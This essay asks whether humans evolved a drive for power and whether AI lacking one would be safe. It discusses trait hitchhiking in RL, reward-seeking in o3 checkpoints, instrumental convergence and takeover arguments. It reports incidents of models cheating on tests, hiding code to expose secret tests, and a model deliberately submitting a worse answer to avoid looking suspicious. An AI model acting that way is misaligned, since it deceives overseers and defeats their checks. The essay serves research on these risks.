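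Selection may also have worked in both directions. Ambitious men who failed could die, and a count of the survivors' children would leave them out. If moderately ambitious men did best overall, selection would have kept the average roughly where it was. Steady selection in one direction also tends to use up the heritable differences it depends on, so heritability would probably not have stayed at 0.3. So a positive correlation today, even if accurate, is poor evidence that the desire for power has been growing stronger.

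The calculation also assumes that the drive already exists and only changes in strength. Tooby and Cosmides (1989) argued in *Adaptation Versus Phylogeny* that complex mental mechanisms take many small steps to evolve, so farming, cities and contraception are too recent to have produced new ones. If so, life under kings could have made an older taste for power somewhat stronger or weaker but could not have created it. Alexander thought that critics exaggerated how much had changed. He saw other people as the most important part of the environment in which the human mind evolved, and people still have to deal with rivals, allies and relatives. His argument is plausible for the struggle to lead a small group but less plausible for giving orders to a million strangers, which nobody did before the first states.

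### Seeking power and abusing it

In Yudkowsky's theory, people evolved both to seek power and to abuse it. Evidence for one tendency isn't necessarily evidence for the other. Seeking power means working to gain or keep control over others, and abusing it means using that control to benefit oneself at their expense. A prince can abuse a throne he inherited without any effort, and a reformer can struggle for power for years and then govern honestly.

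Harems are mainly evidence about the abuse of power, because they show what some men did once they had it. Many of those men were born into power. Betzig's premise that people use whatever power they have explains this behaviour without assuming that power changes them.

For example, suppose a man could steal ten goats from his neighbour but would lose forty if the village punished him. If the chance of punishment is one in two, stealing would lose him ten goats on average, so he doesn't steal. If he becomes chief and the chance falls to one in twenty, stealing would gain him eight on average. He may then start to steal even though he wants goats no more than before, and his neighbours will say that power has corrupted him.

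Yudkowsky's theory also requires the new chief to change, coming to enjoy his privileges and to believe that he deserves them. To test this, researchers would have to separate power from impunity. They could give some people control over others but leave them just as likely to be punished, and give other people no control over anyone but a chance to cheat unseen. If both groups behaved equally badly, fear of punishment would be enough to explain why people usually behave better. If people with power behaved worse even when others could punish them, Yudkowsky's theory would look stronger, though the change could still have a simpler cause, such as constant flattery from people who want favours.

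It is also hard to see how selection could have shaped a response to great power in particular. Most men never had great power, so genes that affected behaviour only in rulers would almost never have made a difference. Smaller kinds of power, such as a parent's control over children or a headman's over the division of food, were much more common. Selection could easily have favoured a tendency to give one's own family the larger share when nobody objected, but evolutionary theory predicts this favouritism towards kin in people at every rank. Corruption in a ruler may simply be the same favouritism with more to give away and fewer people able to object.

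### What direct evidence of an adaptation would look like

Biologists usually decide whether a trait is an adaptation by looking for signs of design. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, take their standard from George Williams, who held in 1966 that a trait counts as an adaptation only if it shows special design for increasing fitness. Symons lists precision, efficiency, economy, complexity and constancy among the signs. A trait that has them does one job well, in a way that would be very unlikely if the trait were a side effect of something else.

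Margie Profet's theory of pregnancy sickness, which Symons discusses, shows how such an argument works. She proposed that the nausea protects the embryo from toxins in food. It comes in the first three months of pregnancy, when the embryo's organs are forming. Bitter and pungent tastes and smells, which often indicate toxins, trigger it, and it makes women avoid foods that have them. The timing, triggers and effect all fit the same purpose. A weakness of the theory is that anthropologists have reported a few societies without pregnancy sickness, nearly all of which live mainly on maize. Symons suggests that a vitamin deficiency may prevent it from developing there. This could be true, but it is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that he criticises in others.

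To make a comparable case for a drive for power, researchers would need to show that people in very different cultures enjoy power for its own sake, and to identify what arouses the desire. If the earlier example of the forager bands is roughly right, the desire should grow when a man has strong allies and weak opponents, and fade when others can easily unite against him. The people who feel it strongly should also not just be the people who like winning at everything.

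How people behave in modern surroundings can help show whether the desire for power is an adaptation. Symons points out that fast food may reveal more about human appetites than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because cooks can give people as much sugar, salt and fat as they like. The nearest equivalent for power may be computer games in which players rule imaginary kingdoms. Many people pay to play them, although nobody really obeys the players and they gain no wives or wealth. This suggests that people enjoy something about ruling in itself, but they may instead be enjoying the planning, the competition or the story.

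A strong desire also doesn't have to be an adaptation for getting the thing people want. Symons cites research on the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who got tobacco and cannabis only recently. About half of the men smoke. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back to get enough for half a day. Heavy smokers had fewer possessions, and poorer men found it harder to marry. No one evolved to want tobacco, which acts on parts of the brain that evolved for other reasons. Some people could crave power in a similar way because it supplies attention, comfort and excitement at once.

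Defenders of behavioural ecology look for evidence of adaptation in how behaviour varies. *What is a human universal* argues that selection shaped how people respond to different conditions, so a predictable pattern of differences between societies can be part of human nature too. Men who take many wives when nobody can stop them, and one wife when the law is strict, could all be following the same evolved rule. The idea is reasonable, but people who were merely good at judging consequences would behave the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which the evolved rule leads people to do something that sensible planning would not, such as clinging to power that plainly makes them miserable.

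Heritability studies do little to show whether the desire for power is an adaptation. Twin studies find that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the variation in most personality traits, so the same is probably true of the desire for power. Selection could then change the desire, but its heritability would not show that selection produced it. Reading ability is also partly heritable, and writing is far too recent for people to have evolved to read. Conversely, traits that selection has favoured for a long time tend to have low heritability. Nearly everyone is born with five fingers on each hand, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has very low heritability even though genes control how hands grow. Alexander and Symons, who disagreed about much else, both rejected the idea that an adaptation has to be heritable in this sense.

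Research on despots and their children lacks most of the evidence that would show a specific drive for power. Ethnographers, chroniclers and anthropologists recorded men's rank, wives and families, but hardly ever measured how much the men had wanted to rule. An old and flexible interest in rank is better supported, because high-ranking animals of many species have more young, and some people try to rise above others even in societies that punish them for it. Pérusse went a little further. After his article *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* drew criticism, he titled his reply "Human status seeking is a Darwinian adaptation". But a person can satisfy a desire for status by being an admired healer or hunter, without having power over anyone.

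## Whether AI lacks the drive, and whether that would make it safe

Yudkowsky's claim about AI was narrower than the reassurance people sometimes take from it. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* mainly defends following rules such as the one against murder, even when murder seems to serve the common good. He argued that people need these rules because they run on "corrupted hardware", and that a society of AIs would not need them if it estimated consequences accurately and had no built-in tendency to become corrupt. Yudkowsky would not push one person in front of a train to save five, but if a well-designed Friendly AI had no other way to save them and decided to push, he wouldn't take this as a sign that something had gone wrong.

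The argument assumes an AI with good aims and sound judgement, so it doesn't show that an AI lacking either would be safe. The rules also protect against honest mistakes. A pilot who has no wish to crash still uses a checklist, because people forget things. An incorruptible AI that was slightly overconfident in its estimates might push people in front of trains unnecessarily.

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew the much wider conclusion that AI systems have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They argued that animals want to survive because of natural selection, which AI systems did not go through. They thought people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance and have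 more offspring. In their view, intelligence is only a means to an end, and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. They accepted that armies would probably use AI as a weapon and that it could put many people out of work, but they expected the robots to stay under human command even in the worst case.

People who worry about AI generally agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and they worry partly because a very capable system could therefore have almost any goal. The argument that AI would be safe because it lacks a drive for power relies on the weak assumption that developers can give an AI exactly the goals they have in mind.

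Zador and LeCun's evidence from animals is also weak. They suggest that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and mention female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy. But Shivani and colleagues found that high-ranking females generally had more young across 86 species. Machines also have no testosterone, so we can learn little about them from its effects in animals. It is more useful to ask whether some other process could give an AI similar behaviour.

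### Wild selection and domestication

Natural selection might be such a process. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will act on AI systems too. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and then criticise it. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems could meet all three, because developers build many different systems and copy the features of the successful ones. Among animals, selection usually favours those that protect themselves and take resources. Altruism evolves in narrower circumstances, mainly when it benefits relatives or others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold for AIs far more capable than people.

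Suppose two companies sell AI negotiators. One never misleads anybody, while the other misleads people when they are unlikely to notice, and gets better prices. Customers switch to the second product and rival companies imitate it. After a few years, most AI negotiators are dishonest, although nobody intended this.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also fit dog breeding. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others, but people decide which ones. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. What selection favours depends on who is selecting, and people select AI systems too. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other language models in the wild and made copies of itself. People are likely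 to reject systems that seem deceitful or domineering.

AI development differs from natural selection in other ways too. Mutations mostly make small changes, whereas engineers can redesign a system from scratch. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so a feature can spread between families of AI systems instead of passing only from parent to offspring.

A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also accept that Hendrycks's argument could hold if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. The systems would then have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates, and selection could favour the most selfish ones.

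They are right that competition alone doesn't have to produce domineering AI, but the comparison with dogs is imperfect because an owner can see when a dog bites, while a developer often sees only what a test records. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned hidden shortcuts in four test environments, such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases a model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. The market for the imaginary negotiators has the same problem. Passengers can avoid an airline with a record of crashes because crashes are public, but a person misled by an AI may never find out.

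Boudry and Friederich discuss AI systems that hide their motives from the people selecting them. They argue that an AI would already need to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selfishness would build up gradually over many generations of AI, but it leaves open whether similar behaviour could arise during the training of a single model.

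### What models can learn from human writing

A large language model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, so it could acquire human dispositions without inheriting genes. The text includes speeches by usurpers, advice to courtiers and novels about ruthless businessmen, along with a great deal of criticism of such people. To predict how an ambitious character will behave, a model has to learn something about how ambition works, but that knowledge does not by itself make the model ambitious.

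There is better evidence that models learn morality this way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites research that found a high degree of moral understanding in language models. He also asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, because the aim was to reduce suffering. GPT-4o had no ancestors whose neighbours punished cruelty. If a model can learn moral reasoning without evolving it, the fact that it didn't evolve doesn't rule out its learning patterns of ambition too.

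Training on text can also change what a model does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers about how various people and organisations liked code to be written, and the code the models wrote changed. The team left out descriptions of AI models following these preferences, because a model might have imitated them.

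This doesn't show that ordinary human writing gives models a desire for power. A direct test would compare a model trained on ordinary writing with an otherwise identical one trained on text with few stories about ambition, and measure how often each took control that its task didn't require. Even a clear difference might only mean that a model sometimes plays an ambitious character when the situation resembles a story.

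If people inherit a specific drive for power, a model that learns from their writing gets at most a second-hand version. But if people mostly learn to want power by seeing what it brings others, a model could learn to want it in a similar way, since books and newspapers describe the rewards of power at length.

### How untargeted traits spread during training

After a model learns from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This looks a little like natural selection, with responses in place of organisms.

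Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the same equation describes both. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. For a language model, it can be written as:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and w is the response's probability after a round of training divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if responses with more of the trait gained probability. The other term is the average of w times any change in a response's score for the trait. This term is zero when a researcher can judge the trait from the response alone, since a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The earlier estimate of how much harems could have strengthened men's drive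 for power used the same covariance, with each man's relative number of children as w.

For example, suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers open with a compliment, and these answers happen to be correct slightly more often than the rest. A round of training that rewards only correctness therefore makes them 1.06 times as likely as before and the others 0.96 times as likely, which raises the share with compliments to 42.4 per cent. If every round changes the odds by the same factor, the share reaches about 83 per cent after 20 rounds.

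Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In the terms used for people, the compliments are a by-product. Their simplest simulation kept the reward fixed and varied how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with response quality. The trait became more common when it went with good responses and less common when it went with poor ones. A trait that no response showed at the start could not spread, however useful it might have been. Even a slight tendency that a model picks up from human text may therefore matter, because reinforcement learning can amplify it.

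They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer that someone had supposedly suggested, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the training. After 100 rounds, the researchers tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. If the suggestions in training had been correct at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. With four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so following the suggestion was a good strategy for a model that was bad at arithmetic.

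This experiment shows that selection during training can spread a trait nobody intended, which weakens the comparison with careful breeders. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change others by accident. But the trait that spread was deference, nearly the opposite of a wish to dominate, so the experiment doesn't fully support either side.

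Whether power-seeking spreads in the same way depends on the scores it earns. Suppose a coding system sometimes gives itself administrator rights that it was supposed to request. If this helps it finish more tasks and the grader checks only for completion, the habit will become more common, but it will become rarer if the grader detects it and subtracts points. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would be much more informative than comparisons with chimpanzees or dogs.

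More varied training may also make a system more likely to reason about how to get reward, as *Physics of RL* argues using a simplified mathematical model. A trick that works in only one of a hundred kinds of task is reinforced only in that one, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all hundred. This reasoning might therefore become more common than the tricks, even if it was much rarer at first.

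### Models that do what the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues investigated whether real models behave this way. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because doing what users intend and doing what the grader rewards usually lead to the same behaviour.

To solve this problem, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and users preferred different styles of computer code. The preferences were reversed between the two copies. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If both copies used the style the grader preferred in their documents, the model was favoring the grader over users. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly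 identified that party.

They then applied it to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. In another, more serious task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

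| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

The later version kept its promise more reliably than the earlier one when the grader supposedly favored honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. These figures don't describe the o3 that the public used, because OpenAI had given neither version any safety training.

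It is uncertain how widely the result applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A single attempt, made during a training course, can't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models side with their graders. Whether it does may depend on the amount of training and the tasks used.

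Reward-seeking also differs from a drive for power. It looks more like the attitude of an employee who cares mainly about his next appraisal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts such systems with "schemers", whose aims require control over all the world's resources. A system that cares only about the reward for its current task has no particular reason to help other copies take over, and people could satisfy many such systems with few resources. The paper also warns that vastly superhuman versions would still pose an enormous risk. One reason, which Højmark and colleagues explain, is that in the extreme case a system that wants reward may try to take control of whatever gives it out.

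The team's method can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Researchers who study ambitious people have the same difficulty.

The comparison with people is closer for the abuse of power. The chief in the earlier example began to steal goats simply because the village was less likely to punish him. A model that behaves well only because a grader rewards it could likewise start to misbehave once no grader is watching. If human corruption comes mostly from impunity, an AI without an evolved taste for power could still abuse it.

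### When a model works around a restriction

Some AI systems have broken rules to complete a task or score well on it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported, in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

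These incidents are serious, but working around a restriction is not by itself evidence of a desire for power. A delivery driver who lifts a barrier to save ten minutes has broken a rule and briefly gained control of the road, but the simplest explanation is that he wanted to deliver the parcel and didn't care enough about the barrier. Reinforcement learning could easily produce the same combination in a model, since the grader rewards finished tasks and may not detect how the model finished them.

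Researchers could look for something more like a drive for power by checking whether a model seeks control that its task doesn't explain. It might take access to ten computers when it needs one, keep the access after finishing, or choose a forbidden route when a permitted one is equally quick. The best evidence would be a model that repeatedly did such things across unrelated tasks, even when they lowered its score. Evidence that humans have a drive for power has to meet the same standard.

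The Mythos case is more worrying than an ordinary shortcut because the model also tried to avoid detection. But hiding the theft could have served the same narrow aim as the theft itself, getting credit for the task.

Two studies also provide evidence on whether cheating leads to wider problems. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests made it much more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, with the average shift in the grader's favour rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned many ways of cheating and used some of them in new situations, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Cheating can therefore spread to new tests without developing into a general drive for control.

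### Power as a means to other ends

An AI may seek power without having a drive for it. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the objection that AI lacks evolved drives. It describes an AI that pilots a robot across a street to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the AI will avoid steering the robot in front of a truck, because it understands that a truck could wreck the robot and that a wrecked robot can't fetch coffee.

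The page applies the same reasoning to resources. More matter and energy would help an AI with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them whether or not it is greedy. An AI could do terrible harm without hating anyone, just as a chess program can beat an opponent without feeling competitive.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would each find power and resources useful for reaching them. It directly counters Zador and LeCun's argument, because an AI could act to protect itself without having evolved a survival instinct. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that power would not corrupt a well-designed AI, since he never suggested that a badly designed one would avoid seeking power.

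The coffee example makes avoiding damage look almost inevitable, but crossing a street carefully is very different from taking over the world. Thorstad argues that writers often move between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. For a catastrophe, they would have to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

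Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to an AI, and taking over some computers without permission would raise its chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent. The computers are then worth 5 points to it. An AI that counts breaking the rule as a loss of 10 points will leave them alone, even though the extra power would be useful to it, while one that counts it as a loss of 2 will take them. But if the task is worth 1,000 points, the computers are worth 50, and the first AI will take them too.

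An AI could therefore become dangerous either because it cares too little about the harm it does or because it cares so much about something else that the harm hardly counts. Thorstad calls these cases "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping", and asks why anyone should expect developers to build such an AI. He accepts that training can give systems the wrong goals. In one simulated garden, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system had to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But these systems were very simple. A modern language model can explain why collecting unused keys is pointless, and Thorstad thinks more capable systems will make fewer such mistakes.

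His criticism of the argument is stronger than his reassurance about AI. GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours shows that it could identify the right answer, but not that it would act on it. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the later version of o3 broke its promise even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. A model's answers to hypothetical questions may also depend on what the questioner seems to want to hear. In one of the team's examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

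Thorstad also says that no known example comes close to a failure that would threaten humanity. This is true of the examples here, since breaking a promise about a piece of code is nothing like overthrowing a government. But recent AI systems have had few opportunities to gain power on that scale. As in the earlier example of forager bands, a man who tries to dominate others only when he is likely to succeed looks like a peaceful man as long as his neighbours can stop him. Likewise, the lack of attempts by an AI is good evidence about it only in situations where an attempt could have worked.

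Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and his colleagues, who treat power as the ability to reach valuable future states. In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a choice of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the best one lies to the right three times out of four. Under most possible goals, the agent therefore does better on the path with more options, and since shutdown removes most of its options, it would usually do better by avoiding shutdown.

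Thorstad concludes that these theorems also fail to establish the strong claim. One reason for doubt is that training does not produce goals at random from all possible goals. If developers mostly produce systems that prefer to stop when asked, it hardly matters that most conceivable systems would not. Keeping options open is also often harmless. For example, a person who saves money instead of spending it has more options without taking anything from anyone.

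Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to think an AI without evolved drives could seek power, but a weaker reason to predict that any particular AI will seek a dangerous amount of it. Whether it does depends on how useful the power would be, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much weight the system gives to the people who would lose out.

### Sympathy and fairness

The argument that AI is safe because it did not evolve faces a difficulty, since evolution probably also helped produce the motives that restrain people. Thorstad says he doesn't rob banks because he cares about other people and about fairness. Boudry and Friederich note that selection can favour helping relatives and partners who return the favour, and the foragers Boehm describes resented bullies and combined against them. An AI that did not evolve would inherit neither a taste for domination nor sympathy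 for its victims.

An AI that lacked both the drive for power and sympathy could still do harm, because sympathy also restrains people who want things other than power. A hungry man may leave a child's lunch alone because he can imagine how the child would feel. An AI that had no interest in ruling anyone but needed a town's electricity for its calculations would have no such reason to leave the electricity alone unless its training had given it one.

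Human tyrants also depend on other people. A forager who bullies his neighbours has to sleep near them, and three of them together are stronger than he is. Even an emperor needs soldiers who will obey him. This dependence has often restrained ambitious people when their conscience did not. A very capable AI running on many computers might not depend on people in these ways, so its motives would matter more than a human's do.

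Training may be able to give AI beneficial traits that it did not get from evolution. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training on such traits to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful, more open to correction, more transparent and harder to push towards harmful behaviour. It also did better on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice, even when the extra training covered only one subject.

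This result is encouraging, although a reward-seeking model could also score well if it recognised what the tests measured. The model's resistance to pressure is some evidence against that explanation. The result also shows that selection during training can spread good traits as well as bad ones. But it doesn't support Zador and LeCun's argument, because the good behaviour came from training. If training can produce something like fairness in a system that never evolved it, it could also produce something like ambition.

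### What survives if the human evidence is granted in full

If Yudkowsky is entirely right about how people evolved to seek and abuse power, an AI would start without a major cause of human tyranny. It would have no inherited reason to want a harem or to favour its sons. We also could not infer from the history of failed revolutions that an AI which took charge for good reasons would later start to enjoy its privileges.

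Yudkowsky's claim would still largely hold. A Friendly AI with good aims and accurate judgement would not become corrupt in the way humans do merely by holding power. This would remove one obstacle to trusting it with responsibilities that would tempt a person. Developers would still need to work out how to build such a system and how to recognise that they had succeeded.

The absence of an inherited drive for power would not be enough to conclude that AI wouldn't want to take over, because every other cause of power-seeking would also have to be ruled out. Suppose an inherited drive, habits acquired in training and the usefulness of power for other goals each had an independent 20 per cent chance of leading a system to seek dangerous control. The chance that at least one would do so is 49 per cent, and removing the inherited drive reduces it to 36 per cent. These figures are invented, and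 the reduction could be much larger if the inherited drive were by far the most important cause.

Strong evidence that humans have an evolved drive for power would also count a little against instrumental convergence. People can plan, and power would help most of them get what they want, so if they rarely sought it without a special appetite for it, its usefulness alone must not be enough to motivate them. But sympathy, fear of their neighbours and the small chance of success also hold people back. We would need to know which of these restraints an AI shared to tell whether it would behave like a person without the appetite.
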